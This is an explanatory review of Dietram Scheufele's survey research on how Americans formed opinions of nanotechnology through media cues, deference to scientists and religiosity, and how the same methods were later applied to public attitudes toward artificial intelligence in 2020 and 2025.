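# Dietram Scheufele's nanotechnology opinion studies and their use in studying attitudes to AI

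## How people judged nanotechnology without knowing much about it

Dietram Scheufele is a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies how the public responds to new technologies. In the 2000s he focused on nanotechnology, which most Americans had barely heard of. He and several co-authors used national surveys to find out what people based their opinions on when they knew so little. In the first paper, published in 2005, he and Bruce Lewenstein of Cornell University pointed to mental shortcuts that people pick up from the media. A 2009 paper examined religion. Scheufele has since applied the same ideas to newer technologies, including artificial intelligence.

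Nanotechnology means working with matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter), where materials can behave unusually. The term describes a scale, not a product, as Besley (2010) points out in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, so a survey question about "nanotechnology" covers both sunscreen and computer chips. The products on sale when the first surveys were done were modest. Flagg (2005), in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, a review for a network of American science museums, listed tennis rackets, ski wax, foot warmers and golf balls. Official ambitions were much larger. Federal research funding more than quadrupled in the decade after 2001, according to Scheufele (2011) in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, and a 2003 law required regular public discussions of the field alongside the research.

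Researchers surveyed people about nanotechnology, which they had never heard of, mostly because of what had happened with genetically modified food. In *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*, UW–Madison's announcement of his first results, Scheufele argued that opponents of those crops had seized the initiative with the label "Franken-foods". Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, feared that political conflict could stifle nanotechnology's development, as it had with modified crops and nuclear power. Nanotechnology also gave researchers a chance to study opinions while they were still forming. Lee and Scheufele (2006) noted in *The Influence of Knowledge and Deference Toward Scientific Authority* that most earlier studies dealt with technologies on which people might already hold strong views.

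There were two competing accounts of how people formed these judgments. Under the science literacy model, people support science more as they know more about it. Besley observes that many scientists seem to believe this. Critics call it the "deficit model" because it attributes public doubt to a lack of knowledge. The rival account describes citizens as cognitive misers, who gather only as much information as they think they need to form an opinion. In slides for a National Academies board, Scheufele (2010) called this behavior "low information rationality": for most people, understanding a complex issue deeply is not worth the effort, and they form an attitude anyway.

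People who haven't studied nanotechnology judge it using mental shortcuts (heuristics), which are simple cues such as a headline, a trusted group or a religious belief. News stories supply many of these cues through their frame, the angle from which they present an issue. A story about a new material can be about scientific progress or about a fight between a company and its critics, and readers may keep that impression even if they forget every fact in the story. In the early 2000s, news stories usually framed nanotechnology as progress. They rarely mentioned health risks or ethics, according to the content studies that Besley reviews.

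A survey can test the two accounts because they imply different links between support and the other measures. Researchers express the strength of each link as a standardized coefficient, which puts every measure on a common scale and holds the others constant. If newspaper reading had a coefficient of 0.30, then of two people alike in every other measured respect, the one who was a standard deviation higher in newspaper reading would tend to be 0.30 standard deviations higher in support. A coefficient of zero means no link. If support depends on literacy, knowledge should have a large coefficient. If shortcuts matter more, people who follow science news should tend to be more supportive than equally knowledgeable people who don't.

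### The 2004 survey

Scheufele and Lewenstein's interviewers telephoned a national sample of 706 adults in the autumn of 2004. The cooperation rate was 43%, and Lee and Scheufele explain that the people who declined might be the ones who knew and cared least, which would make the public look better informed than it was. Interviewers therefore called back repeatedly.

Scheufele and Lewenstein's survey also included a short description of nanotechnology, which was read aloud to respondents. Flagg, who worked from the manuscript, reports that it said scientists can now manipulate materials at the level of tiny molecules, which could lead to extremely small computers or better versions of existing materials. The description mentioned no risks. By Scheufele and Lewenstein's own theory, that made it a frame, and it may have been the first one that respondents new to the subject had encountered.

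Even with this help, about 25% of respondents had never heard of nanotechnology, and only 16% felt at least "somewhat informed", UW–Madison reported. On a quiz of six true-or-false statements, the average score was about four, where guessing would give three. Respondents did no better than chance on whether a nanometer is a billionth of a meter or about the size of an atom, Flagg reports, but most knew that nanotechnology products were already on sale and that experts expected a new industrial revolution. This is roughly what one would expect of people who had learned about nanotechnology from the news. *How the Public Makes Sense of Nanotechnology* (2005), a summary from the National Cancer Institute, also attributes what little people knew to the mass media.

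Many respondents still had opinions about nanotechnology. Half supported its use, and 42% supported federal funding for it. Seventy-four percent agreed that it might bring better ways to detect and treat disease, and 60% agreed that people might lose their privacy because of tiny surveillance devices.

Among respondents who had heard of nanotechnology, 59% supported it overall, compared with 28% of those who had not. Support for federal funding was 49% and 22%, respectively. On its face, this is what the science literacy model predicts, and a scientist reading the press release might understandably conclude that the public only needed to hear more about nanotechnology.

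Scheufele and Lewenstein concluded otherwise, because being aware of nanotechnology is not the same as knowing about it. They put quiz scores, science news use and background characteristics into the same statistical model. After controlling for the other factors, quiz scores no longer reliably predicted support for nanotechnology in general or for funding it, but following science news in newspapers, on television and online still did. If the news affected support only by teaching people facts, this link should have faded once the model accounted for what people knew. The news seemed to give its audience something besides facts, which Scheufele and Lewenstein took to be shortcuts, in the form of mostly favorable impressions from mostly favorable coverage. They judged these shortcuts a key factor in how people weighed risks and benefits and in how much public funding they would support.

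The weak point is that nobody measured which frames respondents had seen. The survey recorded how often and how closely people followed science news, but the tone of that news is known only from separate studies of press coverage, so no respondent's opinion can be traced to a story they had read. Coverage was also so scarce that Besley saw no evidence of the news media driving the debate. He suggests a simpler reading of the same results, that science news use is partly a proxy for interest in science. People who like science read about it, and they may well have liked nanotechnology before reading anything about it.

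### Which shortcuts, and how strong

Chul-joo Lee, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, and Scheufele used the same 706 respondents to study which shortcuts shaped people's views. They focused on deference to scientific authority, the belief that scientists know best and should be left to do what they think is right. To measure it, they had respondents rate three statements from one to ten, including "Scientists know best what is good for the public." Support for nanotechnology was the sum of two ratings on the same scale, one for its use and one for federal funding, so it ran from 2 to 20. This time they measured science news use separately for each medium.

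| Measure | Simple correlation with support | Standardized coefficient in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to scientific authority | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Television science use | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Newspaper science use | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Web science use | 0.28 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Knowledge of nanotechnology | 0.21 | 0.07 |

These five measures, together with age, gender, education and income, account for 30% of the variance in support. That is respectable for a survey of this kind, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

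Other things equal, a respondent one standard deviation above average in deference scored about 1.6 points higher on the support scale. A respondent one standard deviation above average in knowledge, which is about one and a half more correct answers, scored less than 0.4 of a point higher. The small link with knowledge was statistically significant here but not in the 2005 analysis of the same interviews. The two models control for different variables, and an effect this close to zero can be significant in one model but not in another.

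Lee and Scheufele also examined how media use might affect support for nanotechnology. Newspaper and web users knew more about nanotechnology. Viewers of science on television did not, but they deferred more to scientists. Television therefore seemed to influence attitudes through feelings about science, and newspapers partly through knowledge. The strength of an indirect effect is the product of its links, and the link between knowledge and support was only 0.07, so even a newspaper that taught its readers a great deal would change their support very little this way.

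Worry also seems to have limited how much knowledge increased support. Lewenstein co-wrote a companion paper on the same survey. According to Flagg's summary of it, knowledge was less strongly associated with support among people who were worried about nanotechnology than among people who were not.

Everyone answered the survey only once, so the ranking can't establish what causes what. People who already defer to scientists may choose to watch more science on television. Lee and Scheufele concede this and write that settling the order would take repeated interviews with the same people, or experiments. Deference may also rank first partly because of how it was measured. One of its statements is that scientists should get their research done even if it upsets people, and someone who agrees with that is already close to supporting funds for a new field of research. Part of the 0.31 may reflect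 a general liking for science that both measures capture.

Knowledge, for its part, may have had an unfair test. The six quiz questions had a reliability of 0.56, on a scale where 1 means that the items measure one thing without random error. The news measures all scored above 0.9. Random error drags a correlation towards zero, and the textbook correction divides the observed figure by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The support scale had a reliability of 0.82, so for knowledge the simple correlation rises from 0.21 to

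0.21 / √(0.56 × 0.82) ≈ 0.31.

The same calculation raises the correlation for newspaper use only from 0.33 to 0.37, so much of the gap between newspaper use and knowledge may come from a poor quiz. But the correlation for deference, which was measured with a mediocre reliability of 0.65, rises from 0.41 to 0.56 and stays far ahead. These are simple correlations, and the estimates in the full model could shift by more or less. Still, a better quiz would probably have made knowledge look like a modest influence instead of a negligible one, though knowledge would be unlikely to rank first.

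*Making sense of policy choices*, a later paper from 2010 based on a telephone survey of 1,015 adults, reported similar results. Support for funding again had no significant link with factual knowledge, but it was linked to media use, deference, and thinking over the science news one had seen. The last link does not fit the idea that people are cognitive misers, who form opinions with little thought.

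### Does telling people about nanotechnology raise support?

Other polls found the same awareness gap as in 2004, with people who had heard of nanotechnology viewing it more favorably. Some commentators inferred that support would grow as more people heard of it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) called this the "familiarity hypothesis". A survey cannot test it, because people who have already heard of an obscure technology are not a random sample of the public. The legal scholar Dan Kahan of Yale and four colleagues ran an experiment instead, described in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008).

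In December 2006, 1,862 Americans from a standing research panel answered an online questionnaire. Everyone read a neutral two-sentence description of nanotechnology. About 1,500 people then said whether they thought its benefits would outweigh its risks or the reverse, and whether slightly or greatly. The other 350 or so answered the same question after reading two more paragraphs, in random order. One listed benefits, from stain-resistant clothing to new treatments for disease. The other listed concerns that some particles might harm people who breathe them in and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy. Using two separate groups avoided a problem with earlier polls, which had questioned the same people before and after giving them information and so invited them to show how open-minded they were.

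The same gap appeared in the group that got no extra information. Among people who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% thought the benefits were greater and 17% thought the risks were. Among everyone else, the figures were 47% and 40%. The two paragraphs of information did not make people new to the subject more favorable, which they should have done if familiarity produced the favorable view. On a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), the newcomers' average was 2.51 both with and without the information.

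The overall average stayed flat, but the balanced information moved two groups in opposite directions and left them further apart. The questionnaire also measured values, and individualists, who dislike interference with markets and private choices, averaged 2.62 without the information and 2.73 with it. Communitarians, who put collective interests first, averaged 2.70 without it and 2.54 with it.

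The awareness gap probably comes from some third factor that made people both relaxed about risk and curious about new technology. Kahan and colleagues noticed that people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership, nuclear power and pornography, which reading about nanotechnology can hardly explain. These people were disproportionately men, highly educated and individualist. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people enthused by technology tend to learn about new technologies first. Lee and Scheufele's table offers some support for this explanation, since the link between knowledge and support falls from 0.21 to 0.07 once the model includes other differences between people.

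The shifts in the experiment were small, between 0.1 and 0.2 on a four-point scale, and reading two paragraphs on a screen is a poor imitation of following years of news. Flagg describes a larger shift in focus groups, where the share of people who expected benefits to exceed risks rose from 16% to 41% after they had read several pages of background, but this before-and-after comparison has the weakness already mentioned. Besley reports a reanalysis of another 2006 poll, which found that information did turn some undecided people into optimists, chiefly men, Republicans and people with more than a high school education. This looks more like one half of Kahan's result than a general effect of learning about nanotechnology.

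Some of these opinions may not have existed before someone asked. In Kahan's experiment, about 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet about 90% took a position. But when Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues (2005), in *Imagining nanotechnology*, asked whether nanotechnology would improve people's way of life, 35% of Americans and 53% of Europeans answered "don't know". Evidently, the public can look opinionated or undecided depending on how a question is worded and how easily it lets people decline to answer. The cognitive miser account is consistent with both results, though some of the opinions it explains may not have lasted beyond the interview.

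The experiment partly supports Scheufele and Lewenstein's account. Its results go against the science literacy model and support their view that people use cues instead of studying the subject. But it traces those cues to people's own values, whereas the 2005 paper stressed the media. It does not show that the media were irrelevant, because its text was deliberately balanced and the real coverage was not. The nearest test of one-sided coverage is a 2004 telephone experiment by the political scientist Michael Cobb, in which interviewers described nanotechnology in ten different ways, some stressing only benefits and some only risks. According to Flagg's summary, these descriptions shifted opinion by about 10% at most.

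The same frame can also push people in different directions. In a later experiment from Kahan's group, stressing consumer goods made individualists see more benefit in nanotechnology and egalitarians see more risk, while stressing its use to monitor pollution did the opposite. Kahan and Rejeski report that in another experiment, which attributed the arguments to invented experts, people tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When experts of every outlook appeared on both sides, people could no longer choose a side this way, and the views of people with different values moved closer together.

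## How religion entered judgements of nanotechnology

Kahan's group sorted people by their views on markets and equality. Scheufele and his colleagues looked at religion, which can serve as a similar shortcut. Someone who thinks people shouldn't tamper with creation can reach a view on nanotechnology without reading about it. Scheufele believed that religion explained why Americans found nanotechnology less acceptable than Europeans did, according to *Study: Religion colors Americans' views of nanotechnology* (Devitt, 2008), UW–Madison's account of a talk he gave that February. He suggested that Americans with strong religious convictions lumped nanotechnology together with biotechnology and stem cell research, and saw researchers who make materials unknown in nature as "playing God".

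### More than a correlation

In *Religious beliefs and public attitudes toward nanotechnology* (Nature Nanotechnology, 2009), Scheufele, Elizabeth Corley of Arizona State University and three colleagues describe a link between seeing benefits in nanotechnology and having a favorable attitude toward it that is weaker among more religious people. This religious filter is more specific than the claim that religious people like nanotechnology less, which would appear in surveys as a negative correlation between religiosity and support. For example, two people might agree that nanotechnology will bring better cancer drugs, but only the less religious one might treat this as a strong reason to support it.

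An equation makes the difference clear:

support = a + b(benefits) + c(religiosity) + d(benefits × religiosity)

Here a is the starting level of support, b is the effect of perceived benefits for someone with no religiosity, c is the effect of religiosity for someone who sees no benefits, and d represents the filter. Each extra point of perceived benefit goes with b + d(religiosity) extra points of support, so if d is negative, the gain shrinks as religiosity rises.

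Suppose, with invented numbers, that benefits and religiosity both run from 0 to 10, and that a = 3, b = 0.6, c = −0.1 and d = −0.04.

| Invented example | Support if the person sees few benefits (2) | Support if the person sees many benefits (8) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less religious person (religiosity 2) | 3.84 | 6.96 | 3.12 |
| More religious person (religiosity 9) | 2.58 | 4.02 | 1.44 |

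The two people are 1.26 points apart when both see few benefits and 2.94 points apart when both see many. If d were zero, they would be 0.7 points apart in both cases, as in an ordinary correlation. The distinction matters for publicity campaigns because, if the links are causal, convincing everyone of the benefits would raise support in both groups but also widen the gap between them.

Where religiosity's effect as a filter has been measured, it is modest. *Value predispositions as perceptual filters* (Liang, Ho and colleagues, 2015) estimated this effect from a 2010 online survey of 585 Americans. The coefficient for the interaction between religiosity and perceived benefits was −0.06, with all measures standardized. The link between perceived benefits and support for nanotechnology was therefore about 0.12 weaker for someone one standard deviation above average in religiosity than for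 someone one standard deviation below.

Dominique Brossard, Scheufele and two co-authors had already looked for such a pattern in the 2004 survey. *Religiosity as a perceptual filter* (2009) found that people with stronger religious beliefs were less supportive of funding nanotechnology. It also examined whether religiosity changed how knowledge, rather than perceived benefits, was related to support. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, knowing more was associated with greater support only among less religious people. This may partly explain why knowledge mattered so little in earlier analyses of that survey, because a single coefficient for everyone averages the relationship across both groups.

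Religious respondents also tended to see more risk and less benefit. Religion could therefore lower support in two ways, by making people see fewer benefits and by making them give less weight to the benefits they do see.

Scheufele also divided the 2004 respondents into four groups by whether they were informed about nanotechnology and whether they supported it. Both groups of opponents were more religious than either group of supporters, and the informed opponents were the most religious of all. Scheufele concluded that these informed opponents used religiosity as a heuristic for opposing nanotechnology "in spite of understanding much of the science behind it". The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, quoted his account in a blog post, *Claim: Public nano views based on heuristics, not tech literacy*. The blogger, who signs as Christine, remarked that these opponents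 might dispute the words "in spite of".

That objection is fair, because the informed opponents had apparently made an effort to learn about nanotechnology, and cognitive misers avoid such effort. Their religion may have been a considered reason for their opposition. Calling it a shortcut assumes that understanding the science should have made them support the technology.

People also needed to know little to count as informed, since the average quiz score was only slightly above what guessing would produce. And the comparison shows how religious the informed opponents were, not what share of informed religious people opposed nanotechnology. Most informed religious people could have supported it without changing the ranking of the four groups.

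### Comparing thirteen countries

The Nature Nanotechnology paper moved from comparing Americans with one another to comparing countries. The University of Wisconsin Survey Center collected the American data by telephoning 1,015 adults between February and June 2007. *A multilevel model of risk and benefit perception* (Shih, Scheufele and Corley, 2009), a conference paper based on the same survey, reports a response rate of 30.6%. For Europe, the researchers used data on 12 countries from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion poll. Its interviewers had questioned people face to face in late 2005, roughly 1,000 per country in most cases.

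Both surveys asked whether people agreed that nanotechnology is morally acceptable. The researchers scored the answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement) and compared each country's answers with its religiosity score. Johnston (2008) reported in *Do religion and nanotechnology mix?*, an article for the magazine Physics World, that the United States scored about 9 for religiosity on a ten-point scale, the Netherlands 5 and Sweden 4.

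People might be more comfortable with nanotechnology in countries that do more scientific research or teach science better, so Scheufele and his colleagues controlled for national research output and high-school students' performance in science. People in more religious countries still found nanotechnology less morally acceptable. In the university news service's announcement, *For nano, religion in U.S. dictates a wary view* (Devitt, 2008), Scheufele said that "Religion was the strongest influence over everything", but he also called it "one of the strongest predictors", a claim that is easier to defend.

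UW–Madison published some of the underlying percentages in two announcements. The first, in February 2008, gave the shares agreeing in the United States, Britain, Germany and France, and the second, in December, gave the highest and lowest figures.

| Country | Agree that nanotechnology is morally acceptable | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 82.4% (highest) | not given |
| France | 72.1% | not given |
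| Germany | 62.7% | not given |
| United Kingdom | 54.1% | not given |
| Ireland | 33.5% (lowest, according to the December announcement) | not given |
| United States | 29.5% (February announcement) | 24.9% (highest) |
| Italy | not given | 7.3% (lowest) |

Ireland's 33.5% cannot have been the lowest share in a comparison that included the United States if 29.5% of Americans agreed, as the February announcement reported. The December announcement gives no American figure for agreement, and neither announcement explains the discrepancy, so the February percentage is uncertain.

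Italians were the least likely of all to say that nanotechnology was unacceptable. Yet the December announcement lists Italy with the United States, Austria and Ireland as a place where religion plays a larger role and people find nanotechnology less acceptable.

Both statements about Italy can be true, because undecided people as well as objectors can lower an average on a scale from −2 to +2. Suppose that in one country 35% of people answer +1, 7% answer −1 and 58% answer 0, while in another 64% answer +1 and 36% answer −1. Both countries average 0.28, though only the first has undecided people. A low average with as few objectors as Italy had would require many people in the middle.

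Respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed may have considered the matter and come out neutral, or may have no opinion. Shih and colleagues gave undecided respondents a score of 0 in both surveys, so the two groups can't be told apart. If the Nature Nanotechnology paper treated them the same way, some of the apparent moral reluctance could be unfamiliarity. Across the 21 countries that Shih and colleagues studied, only 44% of respondents had heard of nanotechnology. Even in the United States, about 46% of people neither agreed nor disagreed, if the two published percentages are both right.

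The same Eurobarometer asked about embryonic stem cell research, where one would expect religion to matter more. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reported that Italy was among the countries with the highest approval. Ireland was among those with low approval, but around a third of people in the low-approval countries said they didn't know. Many Europeans committed to religious practice approved of the research if it was tightly regulated.

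### From countries to people

Even a perfect correlation across countries would not establish that religious people object to nanotechnology. To use invented numbers again, 70% of people might accept it in a secular country and 40% in a religious one, with believers and nonbelievers in each country accepting it at the same rate. Once you knew where a person lived, knowing whether they were religious would not help you predict their opinion. Something else about the second country, such as its press or its regulators, would have to account for the gap.

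Johnston noticed that the United States, Britain and Ireland were less accepting of nanotechnology than many of their neighbors, despite their reputation for individualism and commerce. In Kahan's experiment, individualists became more favorable to nanotechnology, so reasoning from people to countries also fails here.

The small number of countries is another problem. Johnston wrote that the surveys covered over 30,000 people, but a comparison of national averages has only 13 cases, one per country. Interviewing more people in a country makes its average more precise but does not add a case. A simple regression with religiosity and two controls leaves nine degrees of freedom, which is very few for ruling out the many other differences between countries. The United States is also at the extreme on both religiosity and disagreement, and one extreme case can strongly affect the slope when there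 are so few.

Shih, Scheufele and Corley addressed part of this by including both people and countries in one model. They extended the comparison to 21 countries, with 10,779 respondents in the main analysis, and measured how far each person thought the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed its risks, on a scale from −4 to +4. Only about 6.5% of the variation in these judgments was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country.

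Religiosity was associated with slightly lower scores at both the individual and the country level. Each step up a four-point measure of personal belief went with a score 0.05 lower on a nine-point scale, so the most and least religious people in a country would differ by 0.15. Each additional point of a country's religiosity, on a ten-point scale, went with a score 0.11 lower. The model held each person's moral view of nanotechnology constant, so these estimates leave out most of religion's influence if it works mainly by shaping that view.

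The effect of personal religiosity also differed from country to country, and national wealth, nanotechnology funding and traditional values did not explain why.

Confidence in regulators was at least as important. A country one standard deviation above average in religiosity scored about 0.16 lower, and one that was a standard deviation below average in confidence scored about 0.26 lower. Americans had the third-lowest confidence of the 21 publics, ahead of only Latvians and Greeks. The controls reported for the Nature Nanotechnology paper did not include confidence in regulation, so some of the apparent effect of religion may have been due to distrust.

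Americans' doubts seem to have been specifically moral. The United States ranked tenth of the 21 countries in weighing nanotechnology's benefits against its risks, close to the average and ahead of Britain. A 2005 paper by Gaskell and colleagues found that 50% of Americans expected nanotechnology to improve their way of life, compared with 29% of Europeans. Both results are hard to reconcile with a general religious suspicion of new technology.

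The physicist Richard Jones suggested another explanation in his blog post *Overcoming nanophobia-phobia*. He suspected that Americans heard about nanotechnology in connection with human enhancement and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits, far more often than Europeans did. The examples of religious conflict in Scheufele's paper all came from the United States. Jones wrote that "the fervour of the people who are promoting nanotechnology" might be what mattered.

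This argument is about frames. When asked whether nanotechnology is moral, an American may have been thinking of redesigned human beings, while a Belgian may have been thinking of sunscreen. The idea is untested because nobody recorded what respondents had in mind. If correct, it would also explain why religious Americans grouped nanotechnology with biotechnology.

### What surveys of individuals found

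Studies within single countries avoid the problem of reasoning from national averages, but their findings on religion differ. In the United States, studies have repeatedly linked religiosity to lower support for nanotechnology. Ho, Scheufele and Corley found in *Making sense of policy choices* that highly religious Americans were less supportive of funding nanotechnology than less religious ones. Their data probably came from the same telephone survey that the Nature Nanotechnology paper used. Liang and colleagues found the link again in 2010 with new respondents. But religiosity and deference to scientific authority together explained only 3.8% of the variance in Americans' support, while the full model explained 45.3%. Perceptions of risks and benefits explained the largest share.

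Vandermoere and colleagues got a different result in Germany. *The morality of attitudes toward nanotechnology*, their survey of 750 people, found that traditional religiosity was unrelated to attitudes toward nanotechnology and individual religiosity was only weakly related. Other moral views were much more strongly related. People who doubted scientific and technological progress, or who took a more holistic view of people and their environment, were more likely to have a negative attitude.

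The German result may support Scheufele's earlier claim that people in secular countries such as Germany rarely judge nanotechnology through religion. It also means that people in some countries do not use religion as a shortcut for judging nanotechnology, and that people can object to interfering with nature without being religious. Researchers who ask about religion but not about nature could easily mistake one for the other.

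Scheufele also claimed that more information would not change the minds of religious Americans who rejected nanotechnology. "They are informed," he said in February 2008. This is hard to believe of many of them, because the December announcement reports that Americans knew no more about nanotechnology in 2007 than in 2004, when a quarter had never heard of it.

Liang and colleagues' comparison of the United States with Singapore is the most direct challenge to explaining national differences by average religiosity. They asked 585 Americans and 719 Singaporeans how much guidance religion gave them in everyday life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were nearly identical, at 5.81 in the United States and 5.74 in Singapore. Support for government funding of nanotechnology, also out of 10, was 4.46 among the Americans and 6.29 among the Singaporeans. Such similar levels of religiosity can't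 explain that gap in support, although the Americans answered online and the Singaporeans by telephone, which may have affected the answers.

This American average is also far below the score of about 9 that Johnston reported. How religious a country looks evidently depends on which question researchers ask.

In Singapore, religiosity had no overall correlation with support for nanotechnology funding, but it did affect how much perceived risks mattered. Less religious people supported funding to about the same degree whether or not they saw risks, while more religious people were much more supportive if they saw few. In the United States, religiosity affected how much perceived benefits mattered, but not perceived risks.

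Liang and colleagues suggest that what the religions teach explains the difference between Singapore and the United States. In their account, American Christians worry about whether a technology is moral in itself, while Buddhism, Taoism, Islam and Hinduism put more weight on protecting the natural world, and the survey's risk questions were mostly about pollution. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it. But the highest support of any group in Singapore came from very religious people who thought nanotechnology carried little risk, nearly the reverse of the American pattern.

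## Whether the same explanations hold for AI

When Scheufele and his colleagues turned to AI, they kept much of the nanotechnology questionnaire. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) reports the group's first AI survey, conducted online with 2,700 American adults in February and March 2020. The survey covered support for research, attention to science news, moral acceptability and deference to scientific authority, and included a true-or-false quiz.

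In 2020, Americans were about as unsure of AI as they had been of nanotechnology. Fewer than 15% felt mostly or very informed about any aspect of AI, and the average respondent answered about four of nine quiz questions correctly. When asked whether AI was morally acceptable, 38.3% agreed, 19.9% disagreed and 41.9% did neither. The published American figures for nanotechnology in 2007 were 29.5%, 24.9% and about 46%. In both cases the largest group took no side, though opinion of AI was somewhat more favorable.

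### Why one question about risks and benefits misleads

The group asked about AI's risks and benefits separately, and its nanotechnology data show why that matters. In 2004, interviewers asked whether nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks, its risks outweighed its benefits, or the two were about equal. Most respondents (56.8%) said "about equal", while 29.2% chose benefits and 14.0% chose risks.

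In *Measuring risk/benefit perceptions of emerging technologies and their potential impact on communication* (2011), Binder, Cacciatore and colleagues checked these answers against the same people's ratings of eight statements on a scale from 1 to 10. Four statements described benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and four described risks, such as lost jobs. The researchers averaged the ratings for each set and subtracted the risk average from the benefit average. Of the people who had said that risks outweighed benefits, half rated the benefits higher and only 35.4% rated the risks higher.

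The choice of measure also affected which factors appeared to explain attitudes. Neither knowledge nor attention to science news on television had a significant coefficient when the outcome was the single question, but their coefficients were 0.09 and 0.22 when it was the eight statements. In a separate survey about biofuels, the single question produced almost the same split as it had for nanotechnology (58.5%, 28.9% and 12.6%), which suggests that its format was steering people toward the middle.

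Some respondents who seemed to contradict themselves may have been consistent. The listed risks included runaway self-replicating robots, which few respondents took seriously, but not harm from breathing in tiny particles. Someone worried about toxic particles could therefore say that the risks outweighed the benefits and still get a favorable score. Binder and colleagues accept that their score may reflect attitudes to particular kinds of risk and benefit. This is a reason to choose the statements carefully, but it doesn't resolve the problems with the single question.

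For AI, a single question would put very different people together. Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, sorted a sample of 2,700 Americans into five segments by their pattern of answers:

- The negative saw more risk than benefit.
- The ambivalent saw a lot of both.
- The tepid saw slightly more benefit than risk.
- The ambiguous saw moderate amounts of both.
- The indifferent saw little of either.

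Ambivalent, ambiguous and indifferent people could all answer "about equal", though only the ambivalent think that a great deal is at stake.

### What Americans thought in 2025

In its latest survey, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), the group questioned 2,519 American adults online in October 2025. Almost half (48.6%) thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, and 25.5% thought it would be very or extremely beneficial. Including "somewhat" answers, the totals were 85.6% for risk and 75.0% for benefit, so at least 60% of respondents saw both.

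Even so, 61.2% supported research involving AI. Fewer supported funding it, with 52.1% in favor of industry funding and 46.5% in favor of federal funding. The federal figure is close to the 42% who supported federal funding for nanotechnology in 2004, although the two surveys used different answer scales.

Perceived risk was almost the same across political parties. AI seemed very or extremely risky to 48.7% of Democrats, 47.0% of Republicans and 49.5% of independents. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see large benefits (29.0% against 27.1%) but less likely to support federal funding (44.6% against 54.3%). The party gap in support for industry funding was only four points, so the gap on federal funding probably reflects views of government spending more than views of AI.

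### Has familiarity made people more favorable?

In 2004, people who had heard of nanotechnology were about twice as likely to support it as those who had not, and some commentators expected support to grow with awareness. Nanotechnology never became familiar enough to test this prediction, but AI did. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two Wisconsin surveys. Rice and Wu (2025) cite an estimate in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* that ChatGPT had 100 million active users by January 2023.

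| Share of Americans | Early 2020 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support research on AI | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| See AI as highly beneficial for society | 18.7% | 25.5% |
| See AI as highly risky for society | 32.8% | 48.6% |
| See AI as highly beneficial for themselves | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| See AI as highly risky for themselves | 22.9% | 24.1% |

"Highly" here means the top two answers on a five-point scale.

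Perceived benefits and support for research rose, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, but perceived risk to society rose more. Some of that increase may come from a change in wording, because the 2020 question was about "democratic society" and the 2025 question was about "society". The questions about personal risk and benefit were worded almost the same in both years, and perceived personal risk barely changed.

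Wording is less likely to explain the rise in perceived risk among young adults. In 2020, 30.9% of people aged 18 to 25 saw AI as highly risky for society, slightly below the 32.9% of people aged 65 and over. By 2025 the figures had risen to 57.4% and 44.1%. Everyone answered the same question in each year, yet perceived risk rose more than twice as much among the young. Young adults were also the age group least supportive of federal funding, at 37.0%.

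None of this isolates the effect of familiarity, because AI itself changed. People answering in 2020 might have been thinking of voice assistants or film recommendations, while people answering in 2025 might have had in mind chatbots that can write essays. But people did become more worried about AI as they grew more familiar with it.

### What people know about AI

The cognitive miser account was meant for a public that knew very little. By 2025, many Americans had learned something about AI first-hand. Eom and colleagues found that 53.3% had received a wrong answer from AI that sounded real. They also found that 74.4% knew a definitive answer could still be wrong, and 67.6% rejected the statement that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Respondents who agree with every survey statement would have got that last item wrong.

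More people had encountered an AI error themselves than had heard others say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up (46.6%). People seem to have learned about AI's errors at least as much from experience as from hearsay, whereas hardly anyone in 2004 could have checked a claim about nanotechnology at home.

Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is still narrow knowledge. Someone who judges AI in hospitals or weapons by a chatbot's bad answer is using a shortcut too, but it comes from experience instead of the news. An online survey leaves out people who rarely go online, so it probably overstates how many people have had a bad answer from a chatbot.

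The 2025 report does not relate knowledge of AI's errors to support for AI. The 2020 report compares people by quiz score, and its results give little support to the science literacy model. People with high scores were more likely than people with low scores to see AI as highly risky for democratic society (36.0% against 29.7%), and somewhat more likely to see large benefits (19.6% against 14.4%).

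### Trust in science, and science news

Deference to scientific authority was the strongest influence in the 2004 nanotechnology data, and a similar influence stands out for AI. Eom and colleagues used a broader measure they call the cultural authority of science. It combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society.

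| Share of Americans, 2025 | Low authority | Moderate | High authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support research involving AI | 50.2% | 58.6% | 74.9% |
| Support federal funding for it | 32.0% | 45.2% | 62.2% |
| See AI as highly beneficial for society | 18.0% | 22.1% | 36.6% |
| See AI as highly risky for society | 52.9% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

People who defer strongly to scientific authority are much more supportive and about twice as likely to see large benefits, but they see almost as much risk as everyone else. This pattern would not have been visible if people had only been asked a single question about how the risks compare with the benefits.

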